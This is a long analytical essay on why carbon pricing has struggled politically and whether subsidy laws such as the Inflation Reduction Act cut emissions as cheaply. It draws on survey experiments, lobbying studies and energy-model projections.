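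Bergquist, Mildenberger and Stokes (2020), in *Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support for climate action*, ran two such experiments with 2,476 Americans and 40 policies. Packages became more popular when they included affordable housing, a $15 minimum wage or a job guarantee. Clean energy standards, which require power companies to use more clean electricity, also helped. According to a Climate Advocacy Lab summary, including a job guarantee, retraining for fossil-fuel workers or unionised clean-energy jobs raised support by 6 to 14 percentage points. Common Dreams (2020) quoted the researchers as saying that economic policies raised support by an average of 12 points and didn't drive Republicans away.

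This is the best experimental support for the strategy behind the Inflation Reduction Act, but it supports writing job creation into a bill more than it supports talking about jobs. A politician who changes only the wording of the message should expect a result closer to Bernauer and McGrath's.

Some of the 12 points may also come from people who want a higher minimum wage and would support almost any package that included one. Their support still helps pass a law, as long as the additions don't bring new opponents. Employers who ignore a clean electricity standard might well fight a $15 minimum wage, and the experiments didn't include the effect of employers' lobbying. In other American experiments on bundling, economic additions didn't significantly increase support, and social-justice additions reduced it among conservatives.

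### Beliefs about whether a policy works and who pays

If climate warnings persuade so few people to support a policy, one reason may be that most people already agree with them. For *Fighting Climate Change*, Dechezleprêtre, Fabre and colleagues (2025) surveyed 40,680 people in 20 countries that produce 72% of the world's carbon dioxide. In every country, at least three-quarters agreed that climate change was an important problem, but respondents disagreed much more about what to do.

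Dechezleprêtre and colleagues found that three beliefs best predicted whether someone supported a policy: that it would reduce emissions, that it wouldn't hurt poorer households, and that it wouldn't leave the person's own household worse off. Concern about climate change did not significantly predict support. But Poortinga and colleagues found that worried people in the United Kingdom were more supportive of all eight policies, though perceived fairness was an even stronger predictor. The results may differ because Dechezleprêtre and colleagues also accounted for whether people thought a policy would work, which worried people may be more likely to believe.

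These correlations have the same weakness as Bain's, since people who like a policy tend to believe good things about it. So the researchers also ran an experiment. They showed one group a video about the effects of climate change in their country. A second group saw a video on how three policies work and whom they affect: a ban on combustion-engine cars, a carbon tax that returns money to households, and a green infrastructure programme. A third group saw both videos, and a fourth saw neither.

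The video about climate damage made people more willing to donate to a forest charity and sign a petition, but it barely changed their views on policy. The video about the policies increased support for them, whether people saw it alone or with the climate damage video. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues conclude that information about the dangers does little to raise support for a policy unless people also hear why it would be effective and fair.

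Explaining the policy answers the objection that people actually have. It is neither a catastrophe argument nor quite a co-benefit argument. Explanations don't always work, as Douenne and Fabre found in France. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues cite a study in which telling people the size of their carbon rebate had a very small effect in Switzerland and a negative one in Canada, especially among Conservative voters. Explanations probably work best before a tax becomes a party issue, and when people have some trust in the government that will pay the rebate.

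### From a survey answer to a vote

Washington's 2016 carbon tax, Initiative 732, lost by 18.5 points. To pass it, a better message would have had to persuade about 9.25% of voters to switch from No to Yes, since each switch closes the gap by two votes.

Suppose a message persuades three in every 100 people who hear it, and the campaign gets it to half the electorate. Then the share of voters who switch is

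0.03 × 0.5 = 0.015, or 1.5%.

The tax would have lost by 15.5 points instead of 18.5. To win without reaching more people, the campaign would have needed a message that changed the votes of 18.5% of those who heard it. A message that shifts the margin by three points can change the result only when the margin is below three points.

Even three points is a generous estimate. The 2.6-point gain in the 63-country study was a rise in average support on a scale, which could happen if existing supporters became keener and nobody changed sides. Participants also answered shortly after finishing the exercise, which is why Chan and colleagues call for studies of long-term outcomes. If half the effect had faded by polling day, only 0.75% of voters would switch.

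The participants also didn't hear opposing arguments. In an election, opponents would answer a message about clean air with one about petrol prices, and Poortinga's results suggest that the message about prices would have more effect. Bernauer and McGrath recommended experiments that set messages against each other.

A campaign can repeat a message for months and have party leaders or doctors deliver it. Survey experiments in which people read a single paragraph may therefore understate what such a campaign could achieve.

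Stated support is a poor guide to legislative votes. Resources for the Future's *American Climate Policy Opinions* found that 54% of Americans favoured taxing companies for each ton of greenhouse gas they emit in 2024, down from 66% in 2020. Congress passed no broad carbon tax, even though a majority favoured the policy in both years. The 12-point fall is also several times larger than the effect of any message on policy support in the 63-country study.

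The larger effects from changing the policy may also shrink in actual votes. If Bergquist's 12 points had carried over in full, adding jobs and green spending to the 2016 tax would have passed it. The 2018 fee included both, but it won only 2.7 points more than the 2016 tax, against better-funded opponents.

When a legislature decides on a law, one senator can matter more than 1.5% of voters, but experiments on legislators are rare. One experiment in Chan and colleagues' review involved 335 members of the Canadian Parliament. A health message was no better than an environmental one at getting them to post in favour of climate action on Twitter.

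## Did carbon pricing fail because of its message or because of who paid?

Carbon pricing seems to have failed more because of who paid than because of its message. Both companies and households paid. Coal, oil and manufacturing companies lobbied legislators against it, while households voted against carbon taxes or protested in the streets. Political scientists have mostly written about the companies, and their theories explain the failure of carbon pricing in Congress much better than the protests in France.

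### Why a few large losers can beat many small winners

The economist Mancur Olson argued that large groups find it hard to organise when each member has little at stake. Suppose a carbon price would cost ten companies $100 million each and benefit 100 million people by $20 each, so that the companies would lose $1 billion and the public would gain $2 billion. Suppose also that a $5 million lobbying campaign could raise or lower the policy's chance of passing by ten percentage points.

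A campaign against the policy is worth 10% of $100 million, or $10 million, to each company, so any one of them would pay for the entire campaign alone. A campaign in favour is worth $200 million to the public as a whole. But a person who gives $5 pays for a millionth of it, and the resulting change in the odds is worth about 0.0002 cents to that person, so everyone can want the law and still leave others to pay for the campaign.

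Waxman-Markey, the 2009 bill for a national carbon market, allowed a rare test of this idea. The economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode compared companies' share prices with a betting market on the bill to see which companies investors expected to gain or lose if it passed. *Lobbying against key US climate regulation ‘cost society $60bn’, study finds* (Gabbatiss, 2019) reports that the bill attracted about 14% of all recorded lobbying spending at the time. The expected losers included Ford, Walmart and Marathon Oil, while General Electric was among the biggest spenders that expected to gain.

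Firms that stood to gain from the Waxman–Markey bill outspent those that stood to lose, according to EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, but the lobbying by firms that stood to lose had more effect. Meng and Rode estimated that lobbying by both sides together cut the bill's chance of passing from 55% to 42%.

That supports Olson's conclusion more than his reasoning, because the winners were also large companies and had no trouble organising. Meng and Rode couldn't determine why the losers were more effective. Their estimate also leaves a lot of room for other explanations, since the bill would have had only slightly better than even odds of passing without any lobbying.

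### How polluters block a law, or weaken it later

Carbon-intensive industries have allies in both main parties. The political scientist Matto Mildenberger calls this "double representation" in his book *Carbon Captured*. According to UC Santa Barbara's summary, on the left, industrial unions defend polluters because they fear job losses, and on the right, business associations defend them because they oppose the costs. Whichever party wins an election, part of its coalition has a reason to protect coal or steel.

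One of his main examples is the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty that the United States never ratified. Chicago Policy Review's *Labor, Business, and the Political Barriers to Climate Action* (2021) recounts that a business lobby ran a $13 million campaign about the treaty's costs, and that the United Mine Workers joined coal companies in opposing climate action. The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, objected that developing countries wouldn't have to cut their emissions. The Senate unanimously passed a resolution against such a treaty, which the AFL-CIO supported. President Bill Clinton, whose party depended on union support, had already considered weaker targets to reduce opposition from companies and unions.

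Polluters' influence doesn't always prevent a carbon price. Norway has had one for decades, and Mildenberger finds that the policy systematically shielded industries with political connections. A government can pass a carbon price by shielding the companies most able to block it, but it then gives up some of the emissions cuts.

Opponents can also fight a law after it has passed. In *Short Circuiting Policy*, Leah Stokes studied clean-energy laws in Texas, Kansas, Arizona and Ohio, using 108 interviews and thousands of pages of records from the commissions that regulate utilities (Los Angeles Review of Books' *Energy Policy*). Many of these laws required electric utilities to get a growing share of their power from renewable sources. Stokes found that legislators often couldn't predict what such a law would do, which she calls the "fog of enactment". Once the effects became clear, utilities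 and conservative groups organised across state lines and persuaded several states to weaken or repeal their laws.

These laws didn't charge anyone for carbon, and most customers never saw a separate cost on their bills. This did little to protect the laws from opposition by utilities, which could see the cost.

Breakthrough Institute's *Peering Through "The Fog of Enactment"* points out, however, that some utilities supported state clean electricity standards because the rules helped their struggling nuclear plants. It also objects that fights over payments for rooftop solar often put advocates for poorer customers on the same side as the utilities. Still, Legal Planet's *Renewable Energy Policy After the Federal Retreat* (2026) describes a growing number of states where utility commissions have delayed the closure of coal plants, cut payments for rooftop solar or weakened renewable standards.

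### Whose property loses value

An older explanation for weak climate policy is free-riding between countries. Each country pays for its own emissions cuts but shares the benefits with the whole world, so each would rather let others act. Aklin and Mildenberger (2018), in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, found the evidence for this influential theory surprisingly weak. They argue that if free-riding were the main obstacle, countries would match each other's efforts and do little without a binding treaty. They think conflict within countries over who gains and who loses explains climate politics better.

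Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023) replied to this argument in *Comment*. The argument warrants caution because a country that benefits enough from its own cuts will make some of them whatever others do, but still cut less than it would under a treaty. Action without a treaty therefore doesn't rule out free-riding. The two problems can also overlap. The AFL-CIO's objection to Kyoto was about other countries doing too little, but the federation was trying to protect its members' jobs.

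*Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change* (Colgan, Green and Hale, 2020) explains the domestic conflict over climate policy by what people own. Climate policy lowers the value of "climate-forcing" assets, such as oil fields and cattle farms, while warming lowers the value of "climate-vulnerable" assets, such as coastal property and fisheries. Assets include skills, so a coal miner who would struggle to retrain is in much the same position as the mine's owner. Politics becomes "existential" when one side could lose everything, which leaves less room for compromise.

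These groups can change, unlike Olson's fixed groups of winners and losers. As storms get worse, insurers and coastal homeowners have more reason to organise, and a carmaker that invests in electric vehicles may start supporting rules it used to fight. Each law also changes the value of assets, and therefore how much each side can spend on the next fight. According to *The Decarbonization Bargain*, many high-emitting industries that could switch to cleaner methods have joined environmental groups in asking for public spending. That would help explain why a subsidy law could attract companies that would have fought a tax.

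Ownership doesn't fully explain positions on climate policy. Colgan and colleagues admit that Norway favours climate policy more than its oil wealth would suggest, and they treat culture, identity and political institutions as a second stage that affects how people act on their interests.

### Was the 2010 failure a failure of organisation?

In *Naming the Problem*, Theda Skocpol (2013) explains Waxman-Markey's collapse by putting less weight on what companies owned and more on whom the bill's supporters had organised. She writes that the supporters relied on the US Climate Action Partnership, a group of large companies and environmental organisations that negotiated a plan in private. The companies could bargain for favourable terms inside the group while their trade associations lobbied against the bill outside it. The environmental groups had no such alternative and kept making concessions.

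Skocpol compares this with the campaign for health insurance reform, which became law in March 2010. Health reformers had built a national network of unions and community groups that kept pressing House Democrats when the bill was in trouble, but nobody had built an equivalent for the carbon market.

The campaign had a co-benefit message. Clean Energy Works, a coalition set up after the House vote, spent about $50 million on advertising that promised "Better Jobs, Less Pollution, and More Security". Political consultants also urged environmentalists to talk about almost anything except catastrophic warming. Opponents called the bill "cap and tax" and said it would cost families up to $3,100 a year. In a May 2009 poll, only 24% of respondents said they understood what "cap and trade" meant.

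Skocpol thinks the supporters' ads were too vague to persuade anyone, so better ones might have worked. But she also notes that the bill consisted mostly of deals between companies, unions and other organisations, and gave citizens few direct benefits that supporters could advertise. Health reformers, by contrast, could point to patients whose insurers had refused to pay.

Some supporters of the bill rejected Skocpol's diagnosis. Grist's *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap-and-trade fight* argued that without the filibuster or the recession, the bill would have passed and everyone would have praised the insider strategy. The blogger Joe Romm insisted that the bill had 51 votes in the Senate. Skocpol answered, in Grist's *Learning from the cap-and-trade debate*, that more than two dozen Democrats had voted in April 2009 to rule out passing climate legislation by a simple majority.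 That is a good reply to Romm but a weaker one to the recession argument, since a stronger economy might have made those Democrats less nervous.

Skocpol recommended returning 75 to 80% of the revenue to citizens in highly visible annual cheques. Canada later tried something similar and still abolished its fuel charge, so rebates don't guarantee that a carbon price will last.

### Subsidise first, charge later

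If carbon prices fail because only the losers are organised, a government could try to create organised winners first. Jonas Meckling, Nina Kelsey, Eric Biber and John Zysman proposed this in *Science* in 2015, and summarised the idea as "carrots buy sticks" in *How to beat the climate crisis?* (2015). A subsidy creates wind and solar companies, whose investors and workers want the market for clean power to grow. As these companies expand, their technology gets cheaper, which lowers the cost of switching away from fossil fuels for everyone. A carbon price would also help them by making coal power more expensive, so they have a reason to lobby for it.

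Their main evidence was that 54 countries, states and other jurisdictions had adopted a carbon price by 2013, and nearly two-thirds of them had first required or guaranteed purchases of renewable power (Grist's *Want a global carbon price?*). California and Germany followed this order. But this count can't show whether the earlier policies helped, because it leaves out places that adopted such policies and never priced carbon.

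Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff (2022), in *Policy Sequencing Towards Carbon Pricing*, made that comparison for the G20 economies and other large emitters. They scored each country from 0 to 48 by counting how many of eight types of climate policy it had used in each of six sectors. Countries that adopted a carbon price had higher scores than countries that didn't, and among adopters, those with higher scores tended to have higher prices. Moving from other policies to a carbon price took between 5 and 18 years on average.

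Linsenmeier and colleagues acknowledge that the causation could run the other way, because a government that plans to price carbon may subsidise alternatives in preparation. They also had to leave out Norway, Sweden, Finland, Denmark and Poland because their data were incomplete. These countries adopted carbon pricing early, so the theory may fit them least well.

Another weak point in the theory is that a subsidised company may prefer a bigger subsidy to a carbon price, especially if the price would also raise its own costs. The second step matters for emissions. University of Toronto's *Modelling the impacts of policy sequencing on energy decarbonization* (2026) describes a modelling study which found that a country that starts with subsidies still needs charges or restrictions about as large later on.

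### The case for the message

Survey experiments find that messages have small effects, and this is the usual evidence against the message explanation. But those experiments test people one at a time, and a message might have most of its effect on organisations. A doctors' association may ignore a bill presented as carbon market policy but endorse the same bill presented as a public health measure. The endorsement could bring in members, money and a few legislators, none of which a survey experiment would detect.

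Organisations also have to work out what their interests are. If legislators can't tell what an energy law will do, a union or a small manufacturer probably can't either, and its first impression may depend on how someone describes the bill. Fossil fuel companies seem to have understood this. Colgan and colleagues say that the companies spread doubt about climate science so that the owners of vulnerable assets wouldn't notice the threat and organise. On this view, a warning of catastrophe could be useful even if it persuades few voters, because insurers and coastal towns would learn from it that they have an interest in limiting climate change.

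Germany is the best example of wording that mattered. In 2019 it adopted a carbon price for heating and transport fuels, starting at €25 a tonne in 2021. *Political enablers of ambitious climate policies* (Montfort, Fesenfeld and colleagues, 2025) explains that the system worked like a tax because the price was fixed for the first few years, although it was legally emissions trading. The Christian Democrats, the largest party in government, had promised no new taxes, and the paper calls avoiding that label "key to its political success". The name may have helped more by letting politicians keep a promise than by changing voters' minds.

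Germany's carbon price had other things in its favour besides its message. The country's main industry federation had softened its opposition to climate policy in 2018, Germany faced fines if it missed European emissions targets, and young people were holding large climate protests. Germany had also subsidised renewable power for many years, as Meckling and colleagues would recommend.

A group can join a coalition because of its message and then leave because of what the bill contains. The environmental and labour groups that refused to support Washington State's 2016 carbon tax already wanted climate action, but they didn't want the tax cuts that came with it. Manchin liked the energy security argument, but he also wanted oil and gas leases.

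### Checking both against the cases

If carbon pricing failed because organised groups stood to lose from it, exempting or compensating those groups should help a lot, and a new argument for the same bill should make little difference. If it failed because of its message, the same charge should do much better with a more attractive argument or name.

| Case | Organised losers | Message |
|---|---|---|
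| Waxman-Markey, 2009–10 | Fits: the losers' lobbying was more effective | Doesn't fit: supporters promised jobs and lost |
| France's carbon tax, 2018 | Doesn't fit: drivers protested, while many hauliers were exempt | Doesn't fit: the official argument hadn't changed |
| Washington's tax, 2016 | Doesn't fit: opponents spent less than supporters | Doesn't fit: supporters began with local benefits |
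| Washington's fee, 2018 | Fits: oil companies paid for a large campaign | Doesn't fit: a co-benefit message lost |
| Germany's fuel price, 2019 | Fits: industry had softened its opposition | Fits: the law avoided the word "tax" |
| Clean Electricity Performance Program, 2021 | Fits: a coal-state senator blocked it | Doesn't fit: it offered companies money and still failed |
| Inflation Reduction Act, 2022 | Fits: it mostly paid companies, and fossil fuels got concessions | Fits: supporters stressed jobs and lower costs |
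| Repeal of its credits, 2025 | Partly fits: nuclear power kept its credit, but wind and solar didn't | Doesn't fit: the jobs argument was still available |
| Canada's fuel charge, 2025 | Doesn't fit: households stopped paying, but large emitters didn't | Partly fits: opponents had an easy target |

The organised-losers explanation fits the cases better, but it fails in three of the nine. Canada stopped charging millions of households a carbon price but kept charging a few large emitters, whereas Olson's logic predicts the opposite.

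France and Washington's 2016 tax fit neither explanation. In both cases, many people helped defeat the tax even though each had fairly little at stake. According to Olson, they should not have acted, but his argument depends on political action taking a lot of effort. Marking a ballot takes almost none, and voters don't need to coordinate to reject a tax they think will cost them money. The French protesters did have to organise, but their online petition had already begun that work.

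Which group matters most probably depends on who makes the decision. In a legislature, a few companies or one coal-state senator can stop a bill that would cost most voters little. In a referendum, or an election fought over fuel prices, households matter more. A carbon price on industry avoids much of the opposition from households, and a subsidy avoids most of the opposition from both industry and households. Australia's carbon price faced opposition from both groups at the same time.

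The 2025 repeal is harder to explain this way, because wind and solar companies were well organised and lost their credits anyway.

Political institutions may explain some of the differences between countries. Finnegan (2019) argues in *Institutions, climate change, and the foundations of long-term policymaking* that proportional elections make politicians less likely to lose their seats, so they can impose costs now for benefits later. Close ties between industry and government also make it easier to compensate the losers. Germany and Norway have both features. France, Canada and the United States elect their legislators in single-member districts, where a small swing in votes can lose a party many seats. But electoral safety can't explain Washington's referendums, because nobody's seat was at stake.

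Montfort and colleagues reviewed 120 articles on what stops climate policies and what helps them pass. They found the evidence inconclusive on whether framing can overcome partisan divisions, and describe the effects of framing on its own as relatively small. The evidence that policy design matters is stronger. One analysis they cite combined 70 surveys of about 100,000 people in 26 countries and found that spending carbon revenue on green projects significantly increased support.

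They still recommend talking about benefits, because people often don't notice them otherwise. But their review can't rank the approaches or identify the best combination, and it draws mainly on research about rich Western democracies. They also chose Germany because they expected to find everything there that helps a climate policy pass, which makes it a poor case for measuring how much leaving out the word "tax" helped by itself.

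## Do subsidy laws cut emissions as much, and as cheaply, as a carbon price?

A generous subsidy law can cut emissions about as much as most existing carbon prices have, but each tonne cut usually costs more. For a legislature that can't pass a carbon price, the main drawback of subsidies is therefore their higher cost.

### Why each tonne costs more

A subsidy pays for some cuts that companies would have made without it. Suppose a government pays $30 for each tonne of emissions that companies avoid, and they claim the money for 100 million tonnes. If they would have avoided 60 million of those tonnes anyway, the subsidy has achieved only the other 40 million. The government has spent $3 billion, so the cost of each additional tonne is

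$3 billion ÷ 40 million = $75.

The cost to society can be much lower than this cost to the budget, because it counts only the labour and materials used to make the additional cuts. Of the $3 billion, $1.8 billion simply passes from taxpayers to companies for doing what they had already planned. Avoiding the additional 40 million tonnes must have cost companies less than $30 a tonne, or they wouldn't have done it. If it cost $15 a tonne on average, the cost to society was $600 million.

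But the government has to raise the $3 billion, and most taxes discourage some work or investment. *Economic Implications of the Climate Provisions of the Inflation Reduction Act* (Bistline, Mehrotra and Wolfram, 2023), a paper for the Brookings Institution, a think tank, assumes from earlier research that each dollar raised costs the economy an extra 40 cents. At that rate, raising the $3 billion costs another $1.2 billion, and the cost to society rises to $45 for each additional tonne.

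A carbon tax of $30 a tonne would give companies the same reason to make the additional cuts, and the government wouldn't have to pay for the other 60 million tonnes. If 500 million tonnes of emissions remained, the tax would also raise $15 billion.

Subsidies also leave polluting as cheap as before, so they miss some of the easiest cuts. The Inflation Reduction Act's electricity credits paid a solar farm the same whether it replaced a coal plant or a hydroelectric dam, even though Wyoming's grid emits about eight times as much per kilowatt-hour as Washington State's. A family could get as much for an electric second car that it rarely drove as for its only car. Subsidies can also make electricity cheaper, so people use more of it. A carbon price raises the cost of coal more than the cost of gas and gives people a reason to use less of both.

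That reward comes from higher energy prices, which also have downsides. In the Brookings paper's model of the economy, a carbon tax lowers output and wages, while subsidies raise them. But the model assumes the government can pay for the subsidies with a tax that doesn't discourage anyone from working or investing.

### What the American subsidies were expected to achieve

*Emissions and Energy Impacts of the Inflation Reduction Act* (Bistline, Blanford and colleagues, 2023) compared results from nine models of the American energy system, each run with and without the law. The models projected that emissions in 2030 would be 25 to 31% below their 2005 level without the law and 33 to 40% below with it. The gap widened by 2035, when emissions would be 27 to 35% below the 2005 level without the law and 43 to 48% below with it. The law alone did not meet the country's 2030 target of a cut of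 at least 50% in any of the models.

The models' average projection for 2030 emissions is 72% of the 2005 level without the law and 63% with it. The law would therefore have cut that year's emissions by about an eighth, mostly in the power sector.

Much of the clean investment would have happened anyway. In the Brookings paper's main scenario, electric cars reach 44% of new car sales in 2030 with the law and 32% without it. The credits would have gone to nearly three buyers who didn't need them for every one who did. More than half of the new clean power capacity would also have been built without the law. These shares depend on the model's assumption about how fast clean technology gets cheaper. If batteries had stayed expensive, fewer people would have bought electric cars without a credit, and the credit would have looked more effective.

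Bistline, Mehrotra and Wolfram also modelled a cap on power-sector emissions that would have produced the same cuts each year as the tax credits. The cap works like a market in permits.

| Power sector in 2030 | Tax credits | Equivalent cap |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions below 2005 | 64% | 64% |
| Electricity from coal without carbon capture | 11% | 7% |
| Electricity from gas | 20% | 35% |
| Electricity from wind and solar | 33% | 28% |
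| Cost of generating electricity, per megawatt-hour | $56 | $65 |
| Cost per tonne of carbon dioxide avoided | $83 | $12 |

The cap is much cheaper because it mostly replaces coal with gas, a change that the tax credits don't reward. A country aiming for zero emissions would eventually have to replace much of that gas too, so the cap's cost is low partly because its target was modest. The two figures are also defined slightly differently. The $83 is the average cost per tonne of all the cuts up to 2050, counting public and private spending, while the $12 is what the most expensive tonne would cost to cut in 2030. But even if the true gap is half as large, the subsidies cost several times as much per tonne.

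Subsidies lower electricity prices more than the cap would, because taxpayers cover part of the cost. But the cap would leave less coal in use, so it would probably do more for another co-benefit, the clean air that campaigners in Washington State had promised.

The tax credits still looked better than passing nothing. Economists' recent estimates put the damage from each tonne of carbon dioxide at about $200, well above the credits' cost of $83 per tonne, or $116 after adding the 40% for raising the money. The average cost across the nine models was lower, at $61, with a range from $27 to $102. The cap was not a realistic alternative in 2022, after the carbon fee had failed.

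### Why the expected cost rose

Congress's official estimators expected the law's climate tax credits to cost $271 billion through 2031. The Brookings paper's main estimate was almost three times as high, and its estimates under other scenarios varied widely.

| | Low-cost scenario | Main scenario | High-cost scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax credits through 2031 | $244 billion | $781 billion | $1,070 billion |
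| US carbon dioxide emissions in 2030, below 2005 | 28% | 35% | 40% |
| Cost per tonne avoided in the power sector | $124 | $83 | $63 |

The estimates rose because most of the credits had no overall limit. Anyone who qualified could claim one, so the total depended on how many cars people bought and how many wind farms companies built. For electric vehicles, the official estimate was $14 billion, while Bistline, Mehrotra and Wolfram expected $390 billion. The official estimate was enough to pay the full credit on only 1% of new cars sold in 2030, although almost 7% of new cars were already electric in 2022. The estimators had presumably expected the sourcing rules to exclude most electric cars. But in December 2022 the Treasury confirmed that leasing companies could claim a separate credit without meeting the strict battery rules.

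The law could have stayed cheap only if it barely cut emissions. In the low-cost scenario, high interest rates and expensive equipment discourage investment, and emissions end up about where they would have been without the law. Senate Democrats had announced a cut of roughly 40% by 2030. In the Brookings paper's model, reaching that target takes about $1.1 trillion in tax credits, so the official cost estimate and the promised emissions cut were unlikely to both be right.

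As the estimates rose, opponents also had more money to recover, including roughly $190 billion from ending the vehicle credits. With a carbon price, by contrast, the government collects less revenue if companies cut emissions faster than expected.

### What carbon prices have actually achieved

The estimates for the Inflation Reduction Act come from models, whereas researchers have measured the effects of carbon prices in practice. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations* (Döbbeling-Hildebrandt, Miersch and colleagues, 2024) combined 80 studies of 21 carbon taxes and permit markets. Each study estimated what emissions would have been without the carbon price, often by comparing places or companies that had one with similar ones that didn't.

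Seventeen of the 21 policies had clearly reduced emissions, by between 5 and 21%. The average reduction across all 21 was about 10%. It fell to about 7% when the researchers corrected for publication bias by averaging only the studies large enough to give a reliable answer.

An eighth is more than either average, but the American subsidy law was expected to cost hundreds of billions of dollars, while most of these carbon prices were low. The European Union's price averaged $20 a tonne over the years studied, and the price in a permit market for power plants in the north-eastern United States averaged only $3. Carbon prices also often cover only part of an economy. If a price covers 40% of a country's emissions and cuts those by 10%, the national total falls by 4%.

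Across countries, higher carbon prices don't reliably produce larger emissions cuts. China's pilot markets reduced emissions by about 13% with average prices below $8, while British Columbia's tax reduced them by about 5% at $18. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues think that cuts were probably cheaper in China, and that companies may also have taken a new carbon price as a sign that the government was serious about emissions. Within one country, they still expect a higher price to do more, since people burn less fuel when it gets more expensive. But fewer than ten of the studies covered prices above $30, so there is little direct evidence about the high prices that many economists recommend.

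Almost half of the studies had a medium or high risk of bias, though leaving them out barely changed the average. More than 50 carbon prices had no evaluation.

Green (2021), in *Does Carbon Pricing Reduce Emissions?*, had concluded from 37 studies that carbon prices generally cut emissions by only 0 to 2% a year. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues present their results as substantially larger. The findings may differ partly because Green's figure is annual and theirs is a policy's total effect. A policy that lowered emissions by an extra 1% every year would have cut them by almost 10% after a decade. Even on the higher estimates, the carbon prices adopted so far have cut emissions far less than countries need to meet their targets.

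### Combining charges and subsidies

*Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions* (Stechemesser, Koch and colleagues, 2024) searched emissions records from 41 countries for sudden drops, without deciding in advance which policies to test. It found 69 drops, averaging 19%, that economic growth, population and weather couldn't explain. In 63 of these cases, a database of about 1,500 climate policies showed that the government had introduced or tightened at least one policy within two years of the drop.

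About 70% of the drops followed two or more policies. Emissions usually fell more after bans, building codes and subsidies when governments combined them with other policies. Taxes on carbon or fuel were the exception and did about as well alone. In the electricity sectors of rich countries, the study found no large drop produced by subsidies alone.

The study's main example of a combination is Britain's power sector. The government set a minimum carbon price for power companies in 2013, and emissions fell sharply in 2015 and 2016. Earlier research attributed most of that fall to the carbon price. But Britain had also subsidised renewable power, tightened air pollution rules and announced that it would phase out coal power. It's hard to know how much each policy contributed, and the study's method can't separate their effects.

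The study probably understates the effect of subsidies. A subsidy that helps an industry grow for 20 years may never cause a sudden drop in emissions, and the method could detect only drops of at least 4.5 to 13%. Many of the 1,500 policies were part of the successful combinations and others may have had smaller effects, so the study doesn't show that more than 1,400 of them failed.

The OECD's *What works* (2025) explains that carbon prices worked best where companies make most of the decisions. A power company compares costs every day, while a family replaces its boiler perhaps once in 15 years and may not think much about future gas bills. For homes and cars, governments usually needed a broader mix of policies. Charging companies is also politically easier than charging households.

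Adding even a modest carbon price to the American tax credits might have saved a lot of money. The Brookings paper cites a modelling study by Roy, Burtraw and Rennert, which found that combining the two could cut emissions further and cost the government less, while still protecting households from higher costs.

### Emissions after the rollback

Most of the law's expected benefit has disappeared from the projections. In 2024, the research firm Rhodium Group projected that American emissions in 2035 would be 38 to 56% below their 2005 level. Its *Taking Stock 2025* (King, Kolus and colleagues, 2025) lowered the projected cut to 26 to 35%.

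The new range is almost the same as the 27 to 35% that the nine models had projected for a country without the Inflation Reduction Act. The tax law isn't responsible for the whole change, because the 2025 projection also includes fast-growing demand from data centres, new tariffs and the expected repeal of federal limits on emissions from cars, power plants and oil wells. When King and colleagues assumed that the limits stayed in place, projected emissions in 2040 were 35 to 53% below the 2005 level instead of 26 to 41%. The expected repeal of these limits therefore accounts for a large part of the lost emissions cuts, even though the subsidies got more attention.

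The most recent projection, in *Taking Stock 2026* (Kolus, King and colleagues, 2026), is slightly better. It puts emissions 26 to 29% below the 2005 level in 2030 and 27 to 41% below it in 2040. In the highest-emissions case, gas is cheap, clean technology stays expensive, and emissions barely fall in the 2030s. In the lowest-emissions case, wind and solar keep growing at close to record rates without the credits.

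American emissions rose by 2.4% in 2025, faster than the economy, according to *Preliminary US Greenhouse Gas Emissions Estimates for 2025* (Gaffney and King, 2026). The repeal can't explain much of that, because most of the credits lasted until at least the end of September. For now, the repeal may even be speeding up construction, because developers are hurrying to claim the credits before they expire. Kolus and colleagues expect record amounts of new solar power and storage in 2026 and 2027. The damage would come later, when fewer new projects follow these.

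This has happened before on a smaller scale. The main federal credit for wind power expired six times between 1992 and 2015, and Congress renewed it each time. In the years after it lapsed, new installations fell by 76 to 93%. Those figures exaggerate how many wind farms the credit created, because some developers had rushed to finish projects before the deadline and others probably waited for a renewal.

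### Do subsidies make clean technology cheaper for everyone?

Supporters of subsidies can reply that the cost per tonne in one country leaves out the main benefit. Companies get better at making batteries or solar panels as they make more of them, which economists call learning by doing, and the know-how spreads to their rivals. If American subsidies make a technology cheaper, people in India or Brazil may buy it too, and the resulting emissions cuts don't appear in a model that covers only the United States.

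Learning by doing considerably strengthens the theoretical case for subsidies. Bistline, Mehrotra and Wolfram found that subsidies are better than a carbon tax only if learning by doing is strong. Otherwise, the best policy in their model is a carbon tax with no subsidy. With learning by doing, a subsidy is useful alongside the tax because the two correct different problems. The tax charges for the damage from emissions, and the subsidy pays for knowledge that other companies will use.

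It's much less clear that the Inflation Reduction Act would have lowered costs enough. In the Brookings paper's main scenario, the power-sector credits cost about $780 billion in public and private money through 2050 and avoid 9.4 billion tonnes. To bring the cost down to $15 a tonne, the same spending would have to avoid 52 billion tonnes, more than five times as much. Cheaper technology abroad would have to account for nearly all the difference. The nine-model study by Bistline and colleagues lists these effects abroad among the main unknowns and doesn't estimate them.

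The learning argument is strongest for technologies that few companies have built yet, such as clean hydrogen or advanced geothermal power, because engineers can learn a lot from each new plant. Solar and wind power had become much cheaper before 2022, and King and colleagues found that they could compete with gas without subsidies in many parts of the country. Another American solar farm probably does little to lower the world price of panels, most of which come from China. So the argument justifies only part of what the law paid for.

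The conditions that made the law attractive as a jobs policy could also have made it less effective at lowering costs. A bonus for American-made parts may help new factories reach an efficient size, but it can also encourage developers to buy more expensive equipment. The law could have strengthened or weakened climate policy in other countries. Some might have responded with clean-energy subsidies of their own. In others, including Canada and members of the European Union, industry might have pressed governments to weaken their carbon prices so that factories wouldn't move to the United States.

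Subsidies might still be worth their higher cost if they eventually make a carbon price possible, as the "carrots buy sticks" theory predicts. Stechemesser and colleagues' results partly fit that theory. In the electricity sectors of developing countries, they found large drops in emissions after subsidies or regulations but none after carbon pricing, which was more successful in rich countries. But they had very few cases from developing countries, and weak competition between power companies could also explain the pattern. The OECD adds that carbon prices in those countries were sometimes too low.

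In the United States, subsidies led to some restrictions but not to a broad carbon price. Within a year of the law passing, the Environmental Protection Agency proposed limits on emissions from cars, trucks and power plants. The tax credits would have made these limits cheaper to meet. The Trump administration repealed the vehicle limits in February 2026 and planned to finish repealing the power plant limits that July.

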